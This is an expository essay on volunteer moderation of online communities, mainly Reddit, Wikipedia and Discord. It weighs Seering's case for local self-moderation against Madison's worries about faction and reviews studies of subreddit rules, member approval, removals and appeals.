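# Volunteer moderation of online communities as evidence about self-governed norms

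## How volunteer moderation works and what it could show

In volunteer moderation, unpaid members govern an online community. These moderators can remove posts and ban people, and can usually write the rules. Three large sites depend on them: Reddit, a network of discussion forums; Wikipedia, an encyclopedia written by its readers; and Discord, a chat service divided into separate, often private communities. Each site's owner, the platform, hosts the communities and can overrule them. Companies own Reddit and Discord, and a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, owns Wikipedia.

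Moderation includes more than deleting posts. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, Grimmelmann (2015) used the word for all the governance mechanisms that shape how people take part in a community, to help them cooperate and to limit abuse. Many of these mechanisms are norms, the shared expectations about conduct that members hold one another to. A rule is a norm that the community has written down and published.

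Two early attempts to do with very little moderation failed. In June 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* put up a "wikitorial", an editorial on the Iraq War that any reader could edit, and took it down in under 48 hours because vandals had filled it with pornography. The newspaper had borrowed the idea and the technology from Wikipedia, which survived similar vandals, and Grimmelmann attributed the difference to moderation. *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* (Seering, 2020) describes an older case. CommuniTree, a bulletin board that opened in the San Francisco Bay area in 1978, was coded to resist censorship, so its operators could not screen messages and had trouble deleting them. After a deal between Apple and the US government brought computers into schools in 1982, teenagers found the board and flooded it with obscenities, and it collapsed within months.

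### One insult on three sites

Suppose that a member of a cycling community writes that another member, whom he names, is a thief and an idiot.

A Reddit user posts in a subreddit, a forum that one user created and runs with moderators whom that user appoints. AutoModerator, a program that the moderators configure, checks each new post and can remove it or hold it for review if it contains a word on their list. Otherwise the post appears. Any user can vote it down, which makes it less visible, or report it, which puts it in a queue that the moderators read. A single moderator can then remove it without asking anyone. The author gets an explanation only if a moderator writes one or has set AutoModerator to send one.

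The removal goes into a log that the subreddit's moderators and Reddit staff can read but ordinary members normally cannot. The decision may depend a good deal on which moderator picked up the report. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues observe in *The Gray Area*, a study of 4.3 million entries in such logs, that volunteer moderators often disagree about what to allow. Another moderator with the right permissions can put the post back. If the team also bans the author, he can appeal through Mod Mail, the message system between members and moderators, but the appeal is not independent because the team that banned him also answers it. Reddit staff can intervene as well, and they enforce a separate sitewide Content Policy. For many breaches of that policy, they start with a warning, then suspend the account for three days and then seven, before banning it permanently.

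When someone adds an insult to a Wikipedia article, on most pages it appears immediately, and any reader can remove it without special permission. The page's public history keeps both the insult and its removal, with the time and the account responsible for each. The author can restore the insult, and someone else can remove it again. If the author persists, an administrator steps in. Administrators are volunteers who can block users and delete or protect pages (protecting a page restricts who may edit it). Public logs record these blocks, deletions and protections. An administrator can also hide the offending version in the page history, so that the public can see that a version was hidden but cannot read it.

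An administrator can lift a block imposed by another administrator. On the English-language Wikipedia, a blocked editor appeals on their own talk page, and by custom an administrator who had no part in the block decides the appeal. An Arbitration Committee of volunteers, elected by the editors, sits above this process. Other language editions have their own arrangements. In a small edition, the few administrators may all know each other, which makes an independent second opinion harder to get.

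On Discord, he writes the insult in a channel of a server, Discord's word for a community. One account owns the server and can assign or withdraw every other role in it. A filter called AutoMod can block some messages before they appear. It can limit how many people a message mentions, according to Discord's help page, which also warns that the spam filter will miss things. If the insult gets through, anyone whose role lets them manage messages can delete it. It then disappears for everyone without leaving a gap in the conversation, and no one can restore it. Members whose role lets them open the audit log can see which moderator deleted a message, but not its text, and Discord keeps the entries for 45 days. A ban removes the man from the server, so he can no longer see what people there say about him. The owner, or anyone with permission to ban, can let him back in. Discord does not hear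 appeals against a server's bans, although some servers have their own appeal form.

These differences also affect what evidence is available to researchers. An outsider can reconstruct a Wikipedia dispute from fifteen years ago edit by edit. A researcher who wants to know why a post disappeared from Reddit generally needs the cooperation of moderators or the company, and a closed Discord server may leave nothing to study.

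### How moderators get office, and what the platform keeps

*The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Reddit, the founder of a subreddit governs it along with volunteers the founder appoints. Moderators are ranked by seniority, and they can generally remove those below them on the list but not those above. A moderator quoted in *Moderator Engagement and Community Development in the Age of Algorithms* (Seering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) said that the head moderator of their subreddit, who had created it, was "like the president". Members do not elect moderators unless the moderators choose to hold a vote.

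Seering and colleagues interviewed 56 moderators between 2016 and 2018, 21 from Reddit and the rest from Facebook and the video streaming site Twitch. The sample was not random. When choosing new moderators, head moderators most often picked people who had stood out as good members, though some picked friends or people in other time zones so that somebody would always be awake. Few were trained, and more than two thirds had learned from a sense of the community's values and by doing the job.

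Wikipedia's administrators need the approval of other editors. A candidate answers questions, editors declare support or opposition, and if support is wide enough, a volunteer with the necessary rights grants the administrator tools. Any editor, not just an administrator, may propose a policy change and argue for it on a public page. On Discord, whoever creates a server owns it and can grant or revoke roles without members' approval, and members have no procedure for removing the owner.

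Volunteer moderators depend on software that the platform controls. Grimmelmann described the power of those who own a community's infrastructure as "unappealable", because they decide who can moderate and with what tools. The User Agreement that Reddit (2024) attached to a report under a California disclosure law lets moderators make rules that do not conflict with the company's own. It also reserves the company's right to remove a moderator "at any time and for any reason or no reason", and to overturn any moderator's decision, with no duty to do so. In the same report, Reddit compared its approach to a democracy, in which everyone can vote and organise. This comparison is generous, because Reddit users' votes are on posts and do not decide who moderates.

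### What AutoModerator does

Moderators write rules for AutoModerator, each pairing a condition with an action. The condition might be a word, a pattern of characters, the age of the author's account or the number of reports a post has drawn. The action might be to remove the post, approve it, hold it for human review or attach a prewritten reply. The program checks each new post and comment against the rules and carries out the action when a condition is met. A human moderator can reverse any of these actions.

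AutoModerator enforces a rule only as far as someone has turned it into a pattern. A filter for "thief" would catch the insult in the cycling forum, but also a plea for help from someone whose bicycle a thief had just taken. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, served as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. They found that moderators relied heavily on the program and lacked tools to audit its performance. Members are even less able to audit it, because they can normally see what it did to their own posts but not its list of conditions. Some of the filters may have been written by people who left the subreddit years ago, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). The same article reported a newer, optional tool called Rules Hub, which uses a large language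 model (LLM), an AI system that interprets and produces text, to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule that moderators have written.

### Local knowledge and local faction

The debate over arrangements like these is a small part of an old dispute about who should make decisions. One side favors subsidiarity, the principle that each decision should be left to the smallest group able to make it. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a well-known argument for something close to this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge needed for good decisions is about particular times and places, and that this knowledge is scattered among the people there and a central planner cannot collect it.

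Seering makes a similar case for community moderation. Whether a remark offends depends on context, since "idiot" can be an insult or a running joke between two old friends. A large platform cannot examine every post closely enough to account for local and cultural context, and Seering thought this was unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. (He wrote in 2020, before LLMs came into wide use, so this premise is more dated than his others.) Community members already know the context, so moderation that relies on them should judge better. Seering wanted researchers to work out how it could take on a larger share of the job. Reddit also calls self-moderation the most scalable solution it has seen, though it has a financial interest in that view because it does not pay its moderators.

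The argument depends on people close to a dispute using what they know fairly, but it establishes only that they are better informed. It is also unclear who counts as local. Seering and colleagues found in interviews that moderators often made policy without much feedback from other members, so a decision can be made within a community without most members having much say in it.

James Madison attacked the idea at this weak point in *The Federalist 10*, an essay that a New York newspaper printed on 22 November 1787. He was arguing for a large American union and against leaving power with small states. He began with faction, which he defined as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of others or the lasting good of the whole. He thought its causes could not be removed, because people who are free to think will differ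 and will attach their self-love to their opinions. He concluded that only its effects could be controlled.

The argument then depends on the size of the faction. A minority faction can cause trouble, but the majority can vote it down. A majority faction can use popular government itself to oppress others, and neither morality nor religion will reliably restrain it. Safety therefore depends on either preventing a majority from sharing the same bad motive at the same time or making it unable to act together. Both are harder in a small society. It has fewer distinct parties and interests, so one of them is more often a majority, and the members of that majority are few and close together, so they can more easily "concert and execute their plans of oppression". A large society has more varied interests. Even when a majority there shares a bad motive, its members have trouble discovering their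 own strength, and distrust grows with the number of people who must be in on the plan.

Madison made two further points that bear on moderators. He wrote that nobody may judge his own cause, and that a body of men is even less fit than a single man to be both judge and party. A moderation team is in that position when it hears appeals against its own bans. He also conceded that representatives who answer to too many electors know too little of local circumstances, while those who answer to too few are too attached to them. His remedy was to give the great and general interests to the national legislature and the local ones to the states.

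Madison's theory applies only partly to online communities. He relied on citizens' votes to deal with minority factions. Subreddits and Discord servers have no such vote, so a few people with the right permissions can do what would have taken a majority in his scheme. These communities therefore seem more vulnerable to factions than the small republics he feared. Wikipedia is closer to his model because a faction there needs enough editors to win the discussions in which the community chooses its administrators. A faction managed this on the Croatian-language edition and kept control for about a decade.

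A quarrel in the subreddit for Emeryville, a small city in California, can support either theory. The E'ville Eye's *Emeryville Reddit Moderator Ousted After Growing Complaints of Inaction* reports that users complained for months that a local blogger was swamping the forum, and several said that the founder, its only moderator, had not answered their messages. One of them asked Reddit to replace the founder, which it did within six days, and Reddit later denied his appeal. The new moderator then banned links to the work of anyone under a permanent restraining order in favour of a city employee, a description that appeared to fit the blogger. The moderator polled the members afterwards, and 37 of 53 voters approved, in a forum with about 2,800 visitors a week. The E'ville Eye, a local news site, has a stake in the matter because the founder wanted links to it banned too. On Seering's view,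 the people who had to read the posts knew best how disruptive they were. The case also fits Madison's view of small democracies, since he listed "an obnoxious individual" among their victims.

### Leaving, complaining and sharing a commons

Unlike Madison's citizens, members of an online community can usually get away from a hostile majority easily, which is the main reason to doubt that his pessimism applies to them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation lets down can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. The threat of exit can give a complaint its force. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and an organisation that has lost its best critics can keep performing badly for a long time.

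It is easy to underestimate what people lose when they leave an online community. Leaving a subreddit takes one click, and anyone can start a rival, but the name, the archive and the other readers stay with the old moderators. Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to copy the entire encyclopedia and start again elsewhere, but very few readers would follow. Someone who leaves a Discord server loses access to its conversations and may lose touch with its members.

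For communities that people want to repair and not leave, the usual guide is the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared groups who shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water and asked what the long-lived arrangements had in common. Grimmelmann, who treats online communities as commons too, thought that studying them was in this respect like studying fisheries. Of Ostrom's eight design principles, five concern the matters at issue here:

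- Most of the people whom a rule affects can take part in changing it. Wikipedia's procedures allow this; on Reddit and Discord it depends on the goodwill of the moderators or the owner.
- Those who monitor conduct are members themselves or answer to the members. A public page history lets any reader check on the monitors, which a private log does not.
- Sanctions start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.
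- Members and officials have quick, cheap and local means of settling disputes.
- Where the commons is part of a larger system, governance comes in nested layers, with small units inside larger ones.

The last principle resembles Madison's division of labour, and Reddit outwardly follows it by placing subreddit rules beneath a sitewide policy. Ostrom also separated everyday rules from the rules for making rules. Kiene and colleagues call her top layer, which governs how rules can change, "constitutional". On Reddit, much of that layer consists of the company's software and terms of service, which members cannot amend. The whole list calls for some caution, because many of Ostrom's herders and irrigators had been neighbours for generations and depended on the resource for a living, whereas a subreddit member may be an anonymous visitor who leaves within days.

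Volunteer moderation is relevant to proposals that communities should set AI values, the standards by which an AI system decides what to say, refuse, favour or remove. Written instructions can steer an LLM, and under community-level control a group of users would write them instead of the developer or each individual. The group would have to agree on a text, apply it to people who didn't help write it, handle objections and accept that a company can overrule it. Subreddits and wikis have been doing this in public for about twenty years, and some communities now write rules that an AI system applies.

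Each theory predicts something that the record can confirm or contradict. If Seering is right, rules that members make for themselves should improve conduct and win acceptance. If Madison is right, small communities should fall to factions, and rescue should come from outside. Four questions, put to every case, make the cases comparable:

1. Who makes the rules: the members, the officeholders or the platform?
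2. Who can remove the rule-makers, and has anyone ever done it?
3. Who hears appeals, and did the same people take the original decision?
4. What does a member lose by leaving?

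## What rules do on Reddit and whether members approve of them

The clearest test of whether a posted rule changes conduct comes from r/science, a subreddit for discussing new research that had about 13 million subscribers at the time. In July 2016, moderators removed 1,497 of the 2,186 comments under a post about research on obesity among women. That September, Matias ran a 29-day experiment with the moderators, which he describes in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (2019).

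The experiment randomly assigned 2,190 discussions either to display a notice of the community's rules at the top or to have no notice. The two groups should therefore have been similar on average in every other way, including how contentious their subjects were. Matias compared how many newcomers commented in each group and how often their comments complied with the rules, which he judged by whether moderators removed them.

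The notice raised newcomers' compliance by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by 70% on average. The rise in participation suggests that a list of prohibitions does not drive people away. Matias argued that fear of harassment keeps people out of online discussions and that a visible rule eases this fear. The size of the rise in participation is less certain than its direction, since a preliminary analysis in October 2016 put it at 38%, and the gain in compliance at 7.3 points.

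More newcomers can also mean more work for moderators, even if a larger share of them follow the rules. Suppose that without a notice 100 newcomers comment and 50 of them break a rule. If a notice raises the number of newcomers to 170 and 42% of them break a rule, moderators have 71 comments to remove instead of 50. With effects of this size, a notice reduces the number of rule-breaking comments only where fewer than about one newcomer in five would have broken the rules without it.

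Both groups of discussions had the same rules and moderators, so the experiment measured the effect of showing people a rule. It did not test the claim that Seering's argument depends on, that rules a community writes for itself work better than rules a company imposes. The moderators could also see the notice, which may have changed how they judged the comments beneath it.

A later test of similar messages outside Reddit had a weaker result. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages on 4,081 people who used a simulated social media feed. Some messages described how other people behave or what they approve of, and others appealed to empathy or reputation. None significantly changed engagement with harmful posts, although messages about how others behave increased engagement with fairly harmless ones. The participants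 were using an artificial feed and had not come to join a community with its own rules and moderators, so this was not a replication of the r/science experiment. A notice may work better when readers expect someone to enforce it, but neither experiment tested this.

*Shaping Online Dialogue* (Fang, Yang and Zhu, 2023) found that users interacted more with each other in subreddits whose rules put more emphasis on restricting content. This agrees with Matias's result on participation, but it is weaker evidence because high activity may create the need for more restrictions.

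### Site-wide norms and local ones

Moderators also enforce unwritten norms. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) inferred these norms from the comments moderators removed. They copied public comments as they appeared, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had taken down. They discarded replies to removed comments, since moderators often remove the whole exchange, and kept the 100 mainly English-language subreddits with the most removals. This left about 2.8 million removed comments.

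The researchers were not given reasons for the removals, and they could not see directly whether the moderators of r/nba, a basketball forum, would have removed a comment posted in r/politics. They therefore trained a separate classifier, a program that learns to sort text into categories, for each of the 100 subreddits. Each classifier learned from its own subreddit's comments, half of them removed and half left up, to predict which ones the moderators there would remove. The researchers then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million removed comments, as if each comment had appeared in all 100 subreddits.

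If at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted that moderators would remove a comment, the researchers treated it as a breach of a site-wide norm. To name the norms, they had software group these comments by topic. Three people then read ten comments from each topic and agreed on what was wrong with them. They identified eight kinds of comment that moderators across most of the 100 subreddits would remove:

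- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- claims that another user is too sensitive
- links to pornography
- views for or against Donald Trump, depending on the subreddit
- verbal attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- abuse and criticism of moderators

*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019), a later paper on the same data, lists the same eight norms but gives the threshold as 85 classifiers.

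The team looked for local norms by grouping subreddits whose classifiers tended to pick out the same comments. The six resulting groups each contained between 3 and 43 subreddits and together yielded 21 norms. Four subreddits fitted no group and yielded 15 norms, some of which also appeared in the groups. r/science belonged to a group of heavily moderated subreddits that removed jokes and personal reactions. A norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared in only one group, which contained three subreddits.

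Some local norms would be hard for a newcomer to guess. In r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum, moderators removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule forbade it. They also removed comments that only expressed thanks, which may be clutter to someone reading a discussion with thousands of replies.

The division between site-wide and local norms depends on how well the classifiers imitated moderators. Their average F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses removals or predicts ones that did not happen, was 71.4%. A classifier that learns from the words in a comment can detect slurs easily but has more trouble with remarks whose meaning depends on the conversation around them. This probably makes norms against slurs look more universal, and subtler norms more local, than they are. The three readers could not identify the norm in 32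 of the 100 topics they examined across all the groups. Since the subreddits averaged 5.76 million subscribers, "site-wide" here means common to Reddit's large forums in 2016 and 2017.

### Whether members approve

*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what members think of their communities' rules. The researchers used archived copies of subreddit pages to collect 67,545 distinct rules that 5,225 communities had posted between April 2018 and December 2023. These communities produced about two thirds of all activity on Reddit. The researchers used one LLM to sort the rules by type and another to label 3.8 million posts and comments in which members discussed how their own community was run.

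Averaged across communities, 11% of these posts and comments were positive about the community's governance, 57% were neutral and 32% were negative. When all the posts and comments were pooled, so that large communities counted for more, about 40% were negative. Neither figure is the share of members who disapprove, since people have more reason to mention moderators when their post has disappeared than when everything is working.

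The labels also contain many errors. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) had developed the labelling method in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*. In their test, the model chose the agreed label for 72% of comments, compared with 89% for human readers. Comments can be hard to label because a complaint about moderators can be sarcastic or refer to an incident that only regular members remember.

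Leibmann and colleagues wanted to know which rules are associated with members' approval, but communities that have a given rule also differ in other ways. News forums, for example, are more likely than other forums to have rules about links (53% against 34%), and their members complain more about moderators. In a simple comparison of forums with and without link rules, the rules would appear to cause complaints that are due to the forums' subject.

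The researchers adjusted for this with inverse-probability weighting. They estimated how likely each community was to have the rule, given its topic and size. They then weighted communities with the rule in inverse proportion to that probability, and those without it in inverse proportion to the probability of not having it. Unusual cases, such as a news forum with no link rule, therefore count for more.

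Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 news forums and 100 hobby forums, all the same size, and that a link rule raises the share of positive comments by two percentage points in both kinds.

| Forums | Link rule | Number | Positive comments | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Yes | 80 | 8% | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |
| News | No | 20 | 6% | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| Hobby | Yes | 20 | 16% | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
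| Hobby | No | 80 | 14% | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |

Without weights, forums with the rule average 9.6% positive comments and forums without it average 12.4%, so the rule appears to do harm. This is because most forums with the rule are news forums, where members are harder to please. With weights, each group contains news and hobby forums in equal proportion. The averages become 12% with the rule and 10% without it, which recovers the true difference of two points.

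Weighting corrects only for differences that someone has measured. Suppose the forums with link rules also had moderators who answered messages promptly, and members were really responding to that. The table would contain the same numbers, and anyone using the method would still attribute the two points to the rule. Leibmann and colleagues adjusted for topic and size but thought that other factors very likely remained, including moderators' workload and how much they removed.

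After weighting, the share of positive comments was 1.83 percentage points higher in communities with rules about who may take part than in communities without them. Approval was also higher in communities with rules about what to do, and lower in those with rules about what not to do. Teams that write "be kind" may differ in other ways from teams that write "no insults", so rephrasing prohibitions might not raise approval.

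The researchers also examined 6,645 times a community added a rule, comparing the year before with successive two-month periods afterwards. At first the positive share rose by 0.61 points and the negative share fell by 0.77. In one of Reddit's largest communities, that would mean about 17 comments a week turning from negative to positive. After about six months, the difference from the earlier level was no longer significant.

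Comparing each community with its own past removes most differences of topic and size, but it doesn't account for what else the moderators did at the time. Moderators often add a rule after an incident, when they may also explain themselves to members or recruit help. Leibmann and colleagues suspected that part of the effect came from the signal that moderators were responding, which would explain why the effect wore off. If the rule had made the forum permanently better, one might expect approval to have lasted, unless members soon took the improvement for granted.

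Weld and colleagues had earlier applied the method to 1.89 million posts and comments from January 2020 to June 2021, and their results suggest that approval depends heavily on who moderates and where. The positive share rose by 2.5 points after a community added a moderator who had been active both there and elsewhere on Reddit and who stayed active in the community. It fell by half a point when the new moderator had none of these traits. This agrees with Seering's view that moderation works best when it comes from within a community, but the study measured how members speak of their moderators, which may be weak evidence of how well the moderators judge.

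The effect of strict moderation differed between news forums and other communities. Outside news forums, communities whose moderators removed between 2% and 3% of content had more negative comments about moderators than communities that removed less than 1%. In news forums, the pattern was reversed.

Members of small communities spoke better of their moderators than members of large ones did. The share of discussion of moderators that was positive was about six times as high in forums with fewer than ten posts and comments a day as in those with more than 10,000. One would not expect this from Madison's distrust of small societies, but the measure cannot include the opinions of members whom a faction has driven out. Weld and colleagues also suggested that people in large communities may criticize more freely because they feel more anonymous.

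### Whether moderators delete the criticism

All these figures come from comments that remained visible. If moderators delete complaints about themselves, the figures will overstate approval, especially in communities where members have the most to complain about.

The site-wide norm against criticizing moderators is concerning. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert wrote that the comments behind it came mostly from members unhappy with moderators for removing certain posts, failing to explain decisions, or similar actions. However, the category combines abuse with criticism, and the example the original team printed contains an obscenity aimed at the moderators of r/news. A moderator might remove that comment under an ordinary rule against insults. The finding also depends on predicted removals, and it shows which kinds of comments moderators tend to remove, but not how many critical comments they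 leave up.

Weld and colleagues looked for such a bias in another way, using the text of 263,657 posts and comments that moderators had removed from 100 randomly chosen subreddits in 2017 and 2018. In the average community, moderators removed 102 items that did not mention moderators for every one that did. The team concluded that including the removed items would not substantially change its results, and Leibmann and colleagues relied on this check.

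The ratio offers limited reassurance because it leaves out how often people mention moderators. In a hypothetical forum with 100,000 comments, moderators remove 5,100 that do not mention them and 50 that do, a ratio of 102 to 1. If 1,000 of the forum's comments mentioned moderators, then moderators removed 5% of those, about the same rate as for other comments. If only 100 did, the ratio would be the same, but moderators would have removed half of the comments that mentioned them, and a reader of the surviving comments would get a badly distorted picture.

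Counting mentions of moderators is also a poor way to measure complaints, because it includes requests such as "Mods, please ban this person" and can miss criticism that doesn't use the word, such as a comment that calls the forum censored. Neither measure accounts for people who stopped complaining because they expected a removal or a ban. Settling the matter would require comparing how often moderators remove polite criticism of themselves with how often they remove equally polite comments about other things.

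If only about 1% of the items moderators remove mention moderators, then removing criticism of their own conduct can only be a small part of their work, even if such criticism is often removed. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the site-wide norm that Reddit's moderators spend their time silencing opponents.

### Agreeing with a rule and agreeing with its use

A survey avoids part of this problem because moderators cannot delete the answers. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023), by Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, reports a survey of 798 users of a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, under detailed rules about how to argue. The researchers asked users what they thought of the rules and of how moderators applied them.

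Support for the rules was high, but users often disagreed with moderators about which comments broke them. Depending on the rule, the estimated correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlations were only slightly higher when the researchers asked users to predict the moderators' decisions, so the disagreement arose partly because many users did not know what standard the moderators applied in practice.

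This helps explain how a community can approve of its rules and still complain about its moderators. Nearly everyone in a debating forum can support a rule against rudeness while disagreeing about whether "you clearly haven't read the post" is rude. People who answer a survey about moderation may care about it more than most, and r/ChangeMyView is an unusual forum. But its members like to argue about standards and had detailed rules to read, so one might have expected them to know what their moderators do in practice better than members of other forums would.

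r/AskHistorians is stricter still. Its moderators require in-depth answers that reflect current scholarship, and they remove jokes, guesses and one-line replies. A popular question may have dozens of removed comments beneath it and no answer for hours. Sarah Gilbert studied the subreddit in *Moderating a Public Scholarship Site on Reddit* (2020), for which she interviewed moderators and members and examined the full comment log of one popular discussion. She found that the strict approach helped to build trust in the academic process behind the answers. But people often interpreted the visible removals as censorship.

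Members evidently can value heavy removal if it gives them something they could not easily find elsewhere. Here the purpose is clear, and readers can tell a sourced answer from a guess. This may also be why strict moderation was better received in news forums than in others, although Weld and colleagues did not test this.

The approval of members who stay is a limited form of consent, because people who find r/AskHistorians too severe have probably stopped visiting. Someone who wants to swap jokes about Napoleon can do so in another subreddit. Such departures, which Hirschman called exit, leave a membership that mostly likes the rules. This seems a reasonable way to accommodate different tastes when a forum has many substitutes. The defence is weaker where leaving is harder, as it would be for residents of a city with only one active subreddit.

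### How rulebooks grow and spread

Moderators add rules more readily than they repeal them. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, studied archived rulebooks from 2,281 subreddits between January 2011 and July 2023. They used an LLM to sort each rule into one of twelve categories, and it agreed with the majority of three human readers 67% of the time. They then grouped the rulebooks into seven types, from minimal rulebooks to those that regulated almost everything.

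In the 2011 to 2013 cohorts, between 37% and 51% of subreddits had a minimal rulebook when the archive first recorded their rules. That share then fell sharply, and by 2016 newer communities increasingly started with rules on civility or on what people could post.

Established communities also tended to add rules. Van Koevering and colleagues counted 1,160 moves from a lighter type of rulebook to a heavier one within a month, against 796 in the other direction. Among 2,691 major rewrites, 52% increased the number of rules, most commonly by one. They call this drift "irreversible", which is too strong because two in five of the moves between types were towards lighter regulation, and in 2018 the average rewrite removed more rules than it added.

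Community size was the most consistent predictor of growth in rules, and larger communities were more likely to adopt every kind of rule the researchers tested. Data from Leibmann and colleagues show the same pattern, with an average of about four rules in the smallest communities and nine in the largest. When thousands of strangers arrive in a forum each day, moderators have to tell them what is acceptable, because they can't learn it by watching one another as members of a small forum can.

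Van Koevering and colleagues also traced how rules spread. For each pair of subreddits in each month, they examined whether one adopted a rule that the other already had, and which links between the two predicted adoption. Subreddits that shared moderators were more likely to adopt each other's miscellaneous rules and rules against off-topic posts, but less likely to adopt each other's rules on harassment and advertising. The researchers suggest that moderators can carry simple rules from one subreddit to another, while rules on harassment and advertising need more adjustment to local conditions. Reddit has since begun to limit how many large communities one person can moderate, which may reduce the spread of rules through shared moderators.

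Overall, similarity of topic was the link between forums most strongly associated with the spread of rules. Two forums about video games face many of the same problems, so their moderators may copy each other or arrive at the same solution independently, and it is hard to distinguish these with a statistical model. Having users in common never significantly increased the spread of a rule, and for several kinds of rule it was associated with less spread. If members were carrying norms from one community to another, one would expect more. The researchers think that forums competing for the same people try to offer something different.

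The company also affects the rules moderators write. After Reddit redesigned its site in 2018, communities adopted formal rulebooks much faster. After it banned a number of subreddits in June 2020, communities copied rules against hate speech and harassment more slowly. Van Koevering and colleagues suggest that moderators had less need to copy these rules once Reddit was enforcing them itself.

These findings weaken, but do not refute, the claim that norms are local. Many communities have similar written rules, partly because some moderators work in several communities and Reddit oversees them all. But moderators apply the rules differently. In the study of removed comments, r/The_Donald and r/hillaryclinton, which supported opposing candidates in the 2016 presidential election, fell into the same group of 43 subreddits because their moderators tended to remove the same kinds of comments.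 Whether they removed pro-Trump or anti-Trump comments, though, depended on the subreddit.

Seering's argument holds even if a community borrows its rules, because it depends on moderators knowing the people and the context when they decide a case. An argument from self-government also requires members to help choose the rules, or at least to recognize their own judgment in how moderators apply them. On r/ChangeMyView, members supported the rules but often could not predict the moderators' decisions.

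## Removals, bans and appeals on Reddit

People whose posts disappear often call the decision arbitrary. The word covers three different complaints, and each needs its own evidence. A moderator's decision is arbitrary if:

- no published rule covers what the person did (the rule test)
- the moderators treat similar cases differently (the consistency test)
- the moderators give the person no reason (the reason test)

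A decision can fail one of these tests and pass the others. The unwritten ban on citing Wikipedia in r/AskReddit fails the rule test, but the moderators may have applied it to everyone and explained it each time. If two people trade the same insult and a moderator bans only one of them, the moderator has treated like cases differently, even if the ban message quotes a rule. AutoModerator can apply a published rule to every post the same way without telling any of the posters. A decision that passes all three tests may still be bad, because the rule may be bad.

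### One ban on r/pics

r/pics, a subreddit for sharing pictures, had more than 29 million members when Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023), in *AppealMod*, studied how its moderators handle bans. It has a strict policy on when people may call a picture their own "original content". One of the exchanges that the researchers reproduce began when a user broke that policy and the moderators banned them.

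When the moderators of r/pics ban a user, they send a message through Mod Mail, normally giving the reason. The user can still read r/pics but can no longer post there, and anyone who returns under a second account risks suspension from all of Reddit. To appeal, the user replies to the message, and Reddit automatically labels the first reply an appeal. In this case the user wrote one sentence, a moderator asked for a fuller explanation, and the moderators lifted the ban after some discussion.

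The moderators could also have refused at once, ignored the message, or muted the user, which would have blocked further messages for up to 28 days. In the process that Atreja and colleagues describe, no one outside the moderation team reviews the case.

Reddit requires moderators to let people appeal against bans, according to the same researchers. In its 2024 report, Reddit summarised its Moderator Code of Conduct as an expectation that moderators uphold the sitewide Content Policy and make a concerted effort to remove and report material that breaks it. Those duties address moderators who remove too little, so they offer little help to someone banned for a harmless remark.

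Reddit has accepted no duty to overturn moderators' decisions, so a banned user cannot insist on a review by its staff. It is unclear how often staff reverse individual bans, but they sometimes act on wider problems. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that Reddit opened proceedings under its Moderator Code of Conduct over interference with some Jewish communities, after moderators had asked the ADL for help.

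### Whether people learn from a removal

For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it.

The first figure is weak evidence of how many removals were justified, because the researchers surveyed people whose content had just been removed. The second is relevant to the reason test, but people can fail to understand a removal even when the moderators have explained it. Atreja and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested a new appeal form on 88 banned users of r/pics. In four cases the ban message contained no reason, which the moderators blamed on a software fault. Of the 34 people who completed the form, 11 said they did not know why they had been banned, although the ban message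 gave the reason. The researchers then changed the form so that people had to copy the reason into it before continuing.

Explanations may nevertheless change what people do next. In a companion study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver and his co-authors examined how moderators' explanations related to users' later posts and removals in a sample of 32 million posts. They concluded that moderators could get better results by educating people than by punishing them. The University of Florida's Warrington College of Business describes a similar finding from about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. People broke fewer rules after a removal, and the improvement was larger when moderators had explained the removal.

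Neither study assigned explanations at random, and moderators decide who gets one. They may write a note to a newcomer who used the wrong title format and nothing to a spammer. The newcomer would probably have behaved better afterwards even without the note.

In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of removing a comment, but not the effect of explaining the removal. They studied r/ChangeMyView, where 43 moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. Each removal counts as a formal warning, and the third within six months brings a temporary ban. The moderator usually replies publicly with the reason and instructions for an appeal.

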